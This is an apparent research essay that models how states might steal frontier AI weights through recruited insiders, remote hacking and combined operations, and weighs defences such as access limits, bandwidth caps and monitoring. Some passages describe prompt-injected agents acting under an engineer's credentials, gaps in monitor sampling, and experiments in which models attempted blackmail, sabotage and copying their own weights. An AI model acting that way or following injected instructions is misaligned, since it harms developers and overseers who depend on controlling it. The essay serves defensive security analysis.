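| 5% | 92% | 34% | 80% |

In the top row, the main obstacle is that usually nobody on staff is willing, so even a perfect selection tool could not raise the state's chance of success above 10%. Persuasion or coercion that made 1% of staff willing instead of 0.2% would help the state more than the tool does. In the bottom row, somebody is almost always willing, and the difficulty is finding that person before another employee the state approaches reports it to security. AI that could do this would more than double the state's chance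 of success.

Nobody knows which row describes a real frontier developer. Foreign services are known to have recruited very few of the millions of Americans with access to secrets, which suggests the top row. Saudi Arabia's recruitment of staff at Twitter suggests a row further down, at least for information that seems less important than model weights. The tool is hypothetical, and its rates of 80% and 5% are probably optimistic for a trait as rare and well hidden as disloyalty. A tool that identified half of the willing people and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would give 18% in the middle row instead of 30%.

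A developer could screen its own staff the same way, with better data than a foreign state has. It would then have to decide how to handle the 250 loyal employees flagged as possible traitors.

The figures in the bottom row would change the two-route model's results a great deal. If a recruit has a 75% chance of getting the weights out, as assumed earlier, *r* stays at 0.2, and we ignore the physical routes, the tool raises *h* from 0.26 to 0.60. The state's overall chance of getting the weights rises from 41% to 68%, without any improvement in hacking. With the figures in the top row, it rises only from 21% to 24%.

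Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 30 percentage points to the state's chance of stealing the weights when *h* is 0.26, but only 16 when *h* is 0.60. So if AI turns out to be good at choosing recruits, the weights become easier to steal, and the claim that AI-automated hacking changes little becomes somewhat more accurate.

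## Operations that join people on site to remote operators

In a *combined operation*, a person on site provides access and remote operators exploit it. A state may need one when neither its spies nor its hackers can get the weights alone. For example, a cleaner may be able to leave a device in a server room but not know where the weights are, while hackers who could find them have no way into the network. The two-route formula doesn't cover such cases because it treats spies and hackers as separate teams that can each succeed alone.

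### When both halves have to work

For a combined operation, let *h* be the chance that the person supplies the access, and *r* the chance that the remote operators then get the weights. The state needs both, so its overall chance is

P = h × r.

With *h* at 0.5, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts P from 0.1 to 0.4, so the state is four times as likely to succeed even though its spies are no better than before.

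The table applies the same improvement in hacking to both formulas.

| h | P if either route is enough | P if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.18 → 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 → 0.82 | 0.02 → 0.08 |

When an operation needs both routes, a high *h* makes better hacking more valuable. The opposite is true when either route is enough, because a high *h* then leaves little for better hacking to add. This is why the argument that AI-automated hacking changes little needs *h* to be close to 1. So someone who thinks a leading state can nearly always get a person into place should expect better hacking to matter a great deal, unless that person can also take the weights without help.

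Few people can copy the whole file, but many more employees, contractors and visitors could supply some access. So *h* should usually be higher in a combined operation than in one that relies on an insider alone.

A state can also try everything. Suppose it has a 25% chance through an insider working alone, a 10% chance over the network alone, and a combined operation with *h* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2. Its total chance is 39%. If better hacking raises the network figure to 30% and *r* to 0.8, the total is 69%. The two-route formula, which leaves out the combined operation, would show a rise only from about 33% to 48%. (These figures are invented, and they treat the three attempts as independent, although a company that catches one team will look for the others.)

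### Which real operations needed both

On-site access and remote hacking multiply each other when an operation needs both. American prosecutors describe such an operation in Lausanne, where GRU officers at a hotel stole credentials that colleagues elsewhere used. The NSA's interception of servers also needed both, since the implants were useless without operators to exploit them. The Twitter case didn't, because an employee could look up the account records without help, and better hackers would only have given Saudi Arabia a second way to get them.

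Hacking can also do the job of the person on site. Stuxnet's makers seem to have moved toward this when they infected suppliers instead of relying on someone who knew what they were carrying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent example, a Russian-speaking group that used Claude. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation.

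The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it prepared malware for their phones and computers. It used stolen guest records to identify people of interest, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. According to Anthropic, the group used AI at every stage of its operations. In 2016 the GRU allegedly had to send two officers to one hotel for a similar operation. Hackers may now be able to target an AI researcher at a conference in the same way without sending anyone there.

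A combined operation can also fail before the hackers have anything to do. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Computer Network* concerns Egor Kriuchkov, who tried in 2020 to recruit an employee of a company in Nevada. The company was Tesla, and the offer reached $1 million. The employee would have introduced the malware, and people outside would have used it to steal data for ransom. Because the employee reported the offer instead, *h* was zero and the quality of the malware made no difference. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021. The plot was for profit and had no known state behind it, but a spy service would also run the risk that its recruit reports the offer.

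### The alleged surveillance of Palantir staff

The most detailed recent example of a combined operation is the US case against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian accused of spying on employees of a technology and defence company in Palo Alto. The Justice Department announced the charges on 18 November 2026, and the case has not yet gone to trial. The indictment doesn't name the company, but several news organisations have identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

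KQED's *Russian Spy Stalked Palo Alto Techies for ‘the Motherland,’ Federal Prosecutors Say* reports that prosecutors charged D'iu in a Northern California court with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud. He pleaded not guilty on 24 November and is to remain in custody until at least his next hearing on 17 December, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026). The maximum sentence on all four counts is 21 years.

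Prosecutors say people on the messaging app Telegram recruited D'iu and told him he was working for "the Motherland". He comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, where he recently worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026). His mother says he trained as a lawyer. In June 2026 he flew from Istanbul to Mexico City, and accomplices helped him cross the US border illegally. He then bought laptops, phones, wireless equipment and remote-access software on his handlers' instructions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*.

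D'iu allegedly went to two cafés near Palantir's office to identify employees and photograph their laptop screens. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment, which his handlers could operate remotely to gather data from nearby employees. Each assignment took between a few minutes and three hours. Once he left the laptop at a chosen spot in the middle of the night and came back for it later.

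The handlers also sent D'iu "target packages" on particular employees, including an executive. These listed each person's home address, relatives, career history and "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu allegedly knocked on doors while posing as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. All four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees. Such profiles would be useful for recruiting people or for frightening them, but the published accounts contain no mention of an attempt to recruit anyone.

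D'iu received three cash payments of $15,000 each through couriers, according to an FBI affidavit. Martin notes that the couriers identified the recipient by a method that British police have documented among Russian money-launderers, so the handlers may have hired criminals to deliver the cash. The $45,000 total is less than 0.5% of the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation.

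On 3 September D'iu allegedly followed a Palantir employee for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco. She took back roads to try to lose him, but he ran a red light and kept following until she reached the police, according to *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026). Palantir's security footage showed his rented car outside the office on earlier days. He told police he had wanted to ask her on a date.

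Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) reports that he then changed cars and his phone number and spent time in another state on his handlers' orders. The FBI intercepted forged identity papers sent to him from Kyrgyzstan. When agents searched his home in October, they found about $18,000, a notebook with ten addresses and profiles of at least three employees. Investigators had traced him partly through accounts in his own name, which he had used to search for employees' addresses and ways to avoid US border checkpoints.

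### What the Palantir filings leave unsaid

The filings don't say whether the Wi-Fi equipment collected any employee's data. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to a person familiar with Palantir's thinking, the attempted breach failed. RIA Novosti, a Russian state agency, cites a Bloomberg report that no confidential Palantir information leaked. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and Palantir has an interest in people believing them. An FBI official said the Russian government recruited, directed and funded D'iu, but press accounts of the case don't name a Russian agency or any of the handlers.

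The purpose is also uncertain. The US attorney in San Francisco described an operation to "target and harass" employees because their company helps Ukraine. Nobody has alleged any interest in AI models, so the case is evidence about a method that a weight thief could use, but little evidence of how often states try to steal weights.

If the allegations are true and the breach did fail, it failed on the remote operators' side. D'iu repeatedly got the equipment close to employees without entering the building. He had no obvious technical background, whereas the GRU sent four officers on diplomatic passports to do comparable work in The Hague in 2018. The case suggests a high *h* and a low *r*, the combination in which better hacking adds the most. But much better hackers might also have failed against a well-protected work laptop, and breaking into an employee's laptop in a café would still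 leave them far from reaching a model's weights.

No public evidence shows that anyone used AI in this operation, but it could have helped write the profiles, match faces in a café to names, and read the photographed screens. According to The Next Web, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Profiling a few dozen engineers is a much smaller task.

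AI might have mattered most in operating the Wi-Fi equipment. If an employee stays in a café for 40 minutes, a human hacker has only that long to find a weakness in whatever the employee's laptop exposes. An AI agent could test many more possibilities in the same time. AI could also have warned D'iu not to search for his targets under his own name, but software probably wouldn't have helped with the red light.

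### Workers with false identities

D'iu had to cross a border to get near Palantir's staff, but someone with a remote job can get inside a company from another continent. North Korea has used stolen or invented identities to place thousands of IT workers in foreign companies this way, mainly to earn money for the government. UN experts estimated in 2024 that the workers brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year.

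Many of these schemes need someone on site. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, and the worker controls it from abroad. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops like this. The Justice Department said the scheme had placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A month later, the security firm CrowdStrike said that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in a year, an increase of 220%. (Some of the increase may come from companies looking harder.)

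The North Korean workers use AI to get hired. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise hackers' tricks, hired a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews. It later found that the engineer was North Korean and that the engineer's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The engineer's new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 isolated it within about half an hour. CrowdStrike reported that some applicants had changed their faces live on video.

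AI also helps the workers keep their jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the daily work. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to need years to train such people, so AI removes a limit on how many it can send.

A spy planted at a frontier AI developer would need to be much more capable than the known North Korean hires, or have much better help. Most of those hires held ordinary software jobs, and most seem to have wanted the salary, but some also took sensitive data. In June 2025, American prosecutors said one scheme had obtained export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

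Frontier developers attract such applicants too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before its share listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The targeting by false applicants had already happened, unlike many of the risks companies list in such filings. The statement doesn't include a number of applicants or a country, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic hired any of them.

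### Insider or remote intruder

A North Korean worker who misuses a company login is a planted insider, because the company authorised the access. But like a hacker, the worker never goes near the office, does everything over a network, and is beyond the reach of American police. The police can arrest only the accomplice who looks after the laptop, who may never have heard of model weights.

The label matters because the argument that AI-automated hacking changes little puts people in *h* and AI in *r*. These workers belong in *h*, but AI helps them get hired. Premise 2 still holds if read literally, since lying in a job interview isn't intrusion. But AI has made one of the human routes easier, and in 2024 RAND's experts judged that only states were likely to manage to plant an employee.

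### When a junior insider is enough

A worker hired under a false name will probably end up in a job without direct access to the weights, as will most people a state recruits. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 employees, a recruit chosen at random had a 1% chance of being one of the 50 who can read the full weights. Now suppose 2,000 employees have accounts from which a skilled intruder could work towards the weights. A random recruit then has a 40% chance of being useful. If the state gets five people in, the chance that at least one is useful is 92%, compared with 5% if only the 50 with full read access are useful.

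AI can make up for a junior insider's limited knowledge and access by explaining systems the insider can reach but doesn't understand, and by helping remote operators get from a minor account to an important one. In a 2026 criminal case, Anthropic found that attackers using Claude went from a single stolen developer token (a string that a system accepts in place of a password) to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. No one has reported that an insider was involved, but an employee could have handed over the same token willingly.

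AI-assisted attackers from the same loose criminal group also copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider over a network. That is as much data as a large model's weights. Neither victim is known to be a frontier developer, though, and a frontier developer should watch outgoing data more closely.

Developers tend to judge insiders by what they can reach. The version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* promises controls against basic insider risk but puts "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. For Anthropic, an insider is basic if they can't get access to the systems that process the weights. With good remote operators behind them, a basic insider could become almost as dangerous as a sophisticated one. (A junior employee who works for a foreign state is out of scope anyway.)

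A recruit's position still matters where the weights are well isolated. If ordinary accounts can't reach the weights, or if reading them requires a second person's approval, the remote operators may have no access they can use. In the formula, *r* is then near zero, and recruiting more junior staff will not help.

### AI agents that hold staff credentials

An AI agent that works for an employee may need to read internal documents, change code and start programs on the company's machines, often with the employee's own permissions. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat models with this kind of access as potential insiders. They are writing about the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks.

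Their case starts from official American definitions, under which an insider risk combines authorised access with actions that do harm, whether or not the insider intends it. An AI model can meet both conditions. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor human insiders may not apply to models.

The paper is mainly about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In experiments, models have attempted blackmail and sabotage and have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models won't necessarily behave this way in normal use. Even if a model did copy out its weights, a foreign state would benefit only if it controlled the destination or could access the weights there.

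An agent that outsiders can steer poses a more direct risk of theft by a state. Outsiders can try to steer it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods that opportunistic criminals already use. If an agent with an engineer's credentials followed such an instruction, the attacker would not have to log in, and the company's logs could record actions under the engineer's account that the engineer knew nothing about.

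This could reasonably be called either insider theft or remote intrusion, because the agent has authorised access, like an insider, but the attacker gains control of it by hacking. That is a serious problem for premise 2, because better hacking would then give the state something that can do an insider's job, without the need to find an engineer with debts or spend ten months winning their trust.

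Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. That overstates the similarity for weight theft, because an agent can't carry a drive out of the building. A company can also record everything an agent does, test it thousands of times before trusting it, and cut off its access without a lawsuit. An agent may be easier than an engineer for a state to subvert, but it may also be easier for the company to monitor. There is no public case of a state using a frontier developer's own agents to steal that developer's weights.

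### More people, more chances of being caught

However, each additional person or device in an operation can expose it. D'iu's alleged handlers relied on rented cars, couriers, a parcel of forged papers and a man who searched for his targets under his own name, and several of these helped investigators. A device can also lead to the person who left it, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room allegedly did.

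If an operation has five such parts, each with an independent 10% chance of exposing it before the state gets the weights, the chance that none does is 59%. With *h* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, the chance of success falls from 40% to 24%, about the same as the 25% assumed earlier for an attempt to recruit someone who can copy the file alone. With *r* at 0.2, the chance of success would be 6%. So the risk of exposure makes combined operations less attractive, but hacking good enough to raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 still quadruples their chance of success.

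Faster hacking can also reduce the risk of exposure. If a hidden device has a 2% chance of being discovered each day, it has a 55% chance of lasting 30 days and a 96% chance of lasting two. If remote operators finish in hours rather than weeks, the person on site can remove the device and leave sooner. The formula leaves this out because it treats *h* and *r* as independent. However, transferring a terabyte out in an afternoon is easier to notice than spreading the transfer over four months.

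Some states may not mind much if their people get caught. The FBI said the D'iu case fits Russian intelligence's growing use of "disposable agents", often criminals, for secret work abroad. Maxwell reports that the bureau's director said it had made 167 counterintelligence and espionage arrests since President Trump's second term began, 53% more than in the same period under President Biden. The FBI may be catching a larger share of spies, or there may be more spies to catch.

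An arrest is a bigger setback for a state that wants something from one particular company. Russia can presumably find another young man on Telegram, but after D'iu's arrest Palantir's employees are likely to be more suspicious of strangers with laptops. A state that wants a frontier developer's weights would have only a few other companies to try.

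## What the argument implies for protecting weights

A frontier developer has to split its security budget between protecting its network and preventing theft through its staff, buildings and deliveries. Someone who accepts the argument that AI-automated hacking changes little would spend most of any new money on staff and physical security. Whether that is wise depends on which routes to the weights are open to a state and whether it needs to use more than one.

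### Where the next dollar does most good

Suppose a developer can pay the same price to take ten percentage points off either *h*, the chance of theft by human and physical routes, or *r*, the chance of theft by remote intrusion.

| Situation | h | r | State's chance (P) | Fall in P if h drops by 0.1 | Fall in P if r drops by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough, and people are the better one | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
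| Either route is enough, and hacking is the better one | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The state needs both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In the top row, which fits premise 1, money spent on people does four times as much good as money spent on the network. In the middle row, vetting and guards achieve little until the developer has closed the paths through its network.

The top and bottom rows have the same *h* and *r* but lead to opposite advice. If a state can nearly always get someone inside, and that person can copy the weights, the developer should work on personnel and physical security. If the person can only plug in a device for hackers to use, the developer gains more by stopping the hackers from reaching the weights.

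Equal cuts to *r* and *h* won't cost the same, since developers usually make the cheap fixes first. Taking *r* from 0.2 to 0.1 may cost far more than taking *h* from 0.8 to 0.7. In the bottom row, halving either number halves P, so the developer should choose whichever is cheaper.

A developer at about SL3 doesn't know which row it is in, and it may be in different rows for different states, so it has good reason to start with measures that work whichever route a state uses.

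### Measures that work against several routes

Spies and hackers both have to get about a terabyte out of the company. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching the weights through people, a separate 60% chance of reaching them over the network, and a 50% chance on each route of then getting a copy out, its overall chance of stealing them is 51%. Halving the chance of access through people would lower that to about 40%, while halving the chance of getting a copy out on each route would lower it to 28%.

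Letting fewer employees read the weights protects against both insiders and hackers. An employee without access can't sell the weights, and a hacker who steals that employee's password can't read them. Requiring a second person's approval also works against both, because a recruited insider then needs an accomplice and a hacker needs to take over two accounts. The table uses Nevo's assumption that the chief executive is 98% sure of each person.

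| People who can read the weights | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

Cutting the list to 20 and requiring two approvals would together reduce the risk from 64% to 6%. The real benefit is probably smaller. Two disloyal employees might never discover each other, but a state that had recruited both could introduce them. Colleagues may also approve requests without reading them. And a hacker who controls the software that counts the approvals doesn't need any approvals. This is one reason RAND would build the most critical checks into hardware from SL4 upwards.

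RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure without a sharp cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts generally disagreed most about measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

**Interfaces that don't allow copying.** RAND thinks better interfaces could ease much of this conflict, because most work on a model doesn't require free access to the whole file. A researcher can ask the system to run the model, retrain it or measure something inside it, and get the result without the weights. Hundreds of people could then use the model while only tens could copy it. The interface would also restrict a hacker who had taken over a researcher's account. But it could have flaws, and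 AI is good at finding them, so RAND recommends that an SL4 company keep attacking its own interface to look for them.

**Limits on outgoing data.** RAND also describes a heated debate among the experts about limiting how fast systems with access to the weights can send data out. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely disrupt normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

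They may refer to different machines. A very low limit on outgoing data causes little disruption on a storage server, because no customer is waiting for an answer from it. The public service is harder to limit. Suppose its servers together send customers a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. An intruder who used all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in under three days. But if 1,000 servers share the work equally, each needs to send only 4 kilobytes a second, and an intruder confined to one server at that rate would need about eight years.

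The limit also has to cover every way data can leave the machine. Slowing the company's internet connection doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. An administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's password, can also switch off a limit set in software. At SL4, RAND would therefore enforce the limit in hardware and ban electronic devices near the machines that store the weights.

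**Encryption in use.** Confidential computing keeps the weights unreadable even to the machine's administrator. It works against hackers and most insiders, but less well against someone who can open the server. RAND's experts, who disagreed on other points, overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND judged that it wasn't yet ready for production use.

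### Measures aimed at people and buildings

Vetting can expose a false identity or an undeclared tie to a foreign government, but it can't detect changes after the day of the check. An employee may later fall into debt, develop a grievance or be threatened, so companies also need an insider-risk team to watch for worrying changes and handle reports from staff.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) list what a developer should be able to tell a regulator about insiders, including its background checks, roughly how many people have each kind of access, and whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it in confidence. They would also count the people with access to retired models that are still highly capable, a group that a company could easily forget. They want regulators to receive this information privately,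 because publishing it would help a disloyal employee get round the defences. They warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security.

A confidential reporting channel may be the most cost-effective of these measures. In the earlier example, employees were twice as likely to report an approach as to accept it, so the state had a one-in-three chance of finding a recruit before anyone reported an approach. That chance would fall to one in five if staff trusted the security team enough to report twice as often, and rise to one in two if fear of the team halved the reporting rate.

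Device sweeps look for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters, and restricted areas limit who can plant them. In offices, both measures mainly protect ideas and passwords. They protect the weights directly only around the machines that store the weights, where RAND's SL5 requires that everyone who enters be supervised and that devices undergo routine, rigorous inspections.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after the alleged bugging at OpenAI. If the complaint is right, an employee entered the executive conference room without permission more than once, so a better lock might have prevented the need to sweep the room for bugs.

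Executives need protection as well, and subordinates may find it hard to challenge them. Eric O'Neill, formerly of FBI counterintelligence, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. He suggests training executives to recognise manipulation and giving other people a way to step in.

### What developers were doing by late 2026

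OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, has run its corporate security since August 2025. Constantin, relaying the *Financial Times*, says turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of OpenAI's offices, which have separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Anthropic has hired people with US intelligence backgrounds for "internal risk" jobs looking for threats among employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper's source for each company was a person familiar with its plans.

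Hiring figures also support this. Ma cites data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI went from nine hires in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia made 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires probably cost it between $7 million and $17 million a year. By comparison, RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a single standard state operation.

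This doesn't mean the companies accept premise 1. They already employed many network specialists but few former spies, so they may be filling that gap.

Anthropic's technical measures are easier to check against the routes to theft, because the company has published a list of ten, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises. The list includes limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, a network divided into separate parts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. These can hinder insiders as well as hackers.

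Four other measures are physical security keys, approval of individual devices, hourly renewal of privileged logins, and refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations. They mainly check that the person logging in is really the employee, so a recruited engineer at the usual desk passes all four. The list doesn't include confidential computing, though Anthropic may use it without saying so. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten measures and didn't specify which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies them.

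Anthropic has also begun to share some secrets with fewer employees. Until July 2026, it had to share the unredacted version of its risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires it to share that version with at least 200 employees, and gives the company's growth as one reason for the change.

### What their commitments leave out

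Anthropic's main security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), still doesn't cover the threat from insiders who work for a state. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

That same month Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic said the dangers ASL-3 addressed didn't depend much on theft by employees. Its main concern was that large numbers of people might get help with chemical or biological weapons, which it thought was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through a stolen copy. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the model.

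This reasoning makes some sense for that danger but offers little comfort about states, since a state needs only one such employee.

Anthropic had earlier called protection against sophisticated insiders unnecessary. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it wrote instead that this protection would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy the same month, but its own plan is still to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and in the August report it again excluded sophisticated insiders from their scope.

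The current policy recommends a much stronger standard for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue that no user backed by a leading state, and no malicious employee with the highest level of access, could do significantly more catastrophic harm. It expects this to require security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

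Other companies' exclusions are harder to find because their commitments are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much more than security, and they measure companies' written policies rather than their actions.

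Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Under California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company that admits it can't stop a state-backed insider may therefore be no more vulnerable than one that doesn't mention the subject.

### What AI gives the defence

AI can help trace a spy after the fact, as OpenAI says its models did with the hidden recorder. The developer would benefit much more from noticing an insider before they get a copy of the weights out.

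Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". A language model can read far more than a human team and can consider context, such as whether an engineer's current project explains a strange request.

Anthropic's internal monitoring still needs improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a system that checks internal use of the company's models for dangerous behaviour by the AI. For one broad class of requests, the system examines only 0.2%. If an insider made 100 such requests while looking for the weights, and the system sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of examining at least one. In one incident, unmonitored AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive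 resources. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing, and it had no monitoring record to explain what the agents had been trying to do.

People outside the company can also be the first to notice misuse. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms used Anthropic models they weren't supposed to have access to, including one of its most capable, though they didn't get any weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, and cut off their access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

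AI could also reduce the number of people who need access to the weights. If agents move the files, restart failed training runs and test new versions, fewer engineers need permission to do so. This replaces employees, whom a state could recruit, with agents that it might be able to hijack. The exchange looks worthwhile if the agents have no way to copy the weights. If they are given the engineers' permissions, better hacking becomes more dangerous.

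### False alarms and the cost of watching staff

Malicious insiders are so rare that even a good monitor will mostly flag innocent people, as the screening example showed. Continuous monitoring makes this worse because each employee can be wrongly flagged every day. Suppose a system watches 5,000 people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each working day. That is five false alarms a day and about 1,250 a year. If the company has one real spy every five years, investigators will handle more than 6,000 false alarms for each spy, and they may start to rush their investigations.

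Watching only the 50 people who can read the weights, at the same error rate, would produce about 12 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate properly. So a shorter access list also makes monitoring more useful. The company would miss some junior recruits, but a recruit who helps hackers still has to get them to the weights, and alarms on the weights can catch the attempt.

Monitoring takes privacy from employees who have done nothing wrong. A system that searches their messages for signs of debt, divorce or resentment will collect a great deal of personal information about them, and a hacker who broke into it could use that information to identify likely recruits. Monitoring can also deter people from reporting safety problems. Anthropic promises its staff an anonymous way to report them, but an employee who knows that the company logs everything may doubt how anonymous it is.

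One reply is that people with access to something this dangerous should expect less privacy, as staff at nuclear weapons laboratories do. This is persuasive for the 50 but much less so for the other 4,950. A company can also monitor mainly what happens to the weights, and look into employees' private lives only when it has a specific reason.

Foreign-born employees are likely to bear more of the suspicion, as happened recently in American science. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department ended it in 2022, saying that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that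 about six in ten had thought about leaving the country.

Driving such people away can give a rival state more than a spy would. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

A security officer could answer that foreign ties do matter, because a government can threaten an engineer's parents only if it can reach them. A company that ignored this would fail both the engineer and itself. But it can apply the same checks to everyone who can copy the weights, wherever they were born, and give extra help to anyone a foreign government could pressure. If an engineer's visa depends on the job, for example, the company can promise that reporting a threat won't end the sponsorship.

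Technical controls avoid much of this problem because they don't require guessing who is disloyal. A limit on outgoing data slows down a recruited American, a threatened immigrant and a hacker in Beijing equally. Someone still has to install and administer the limit, so a developer can't stop vetting people, but it can make the group that needs close watching small enough to know its members well.
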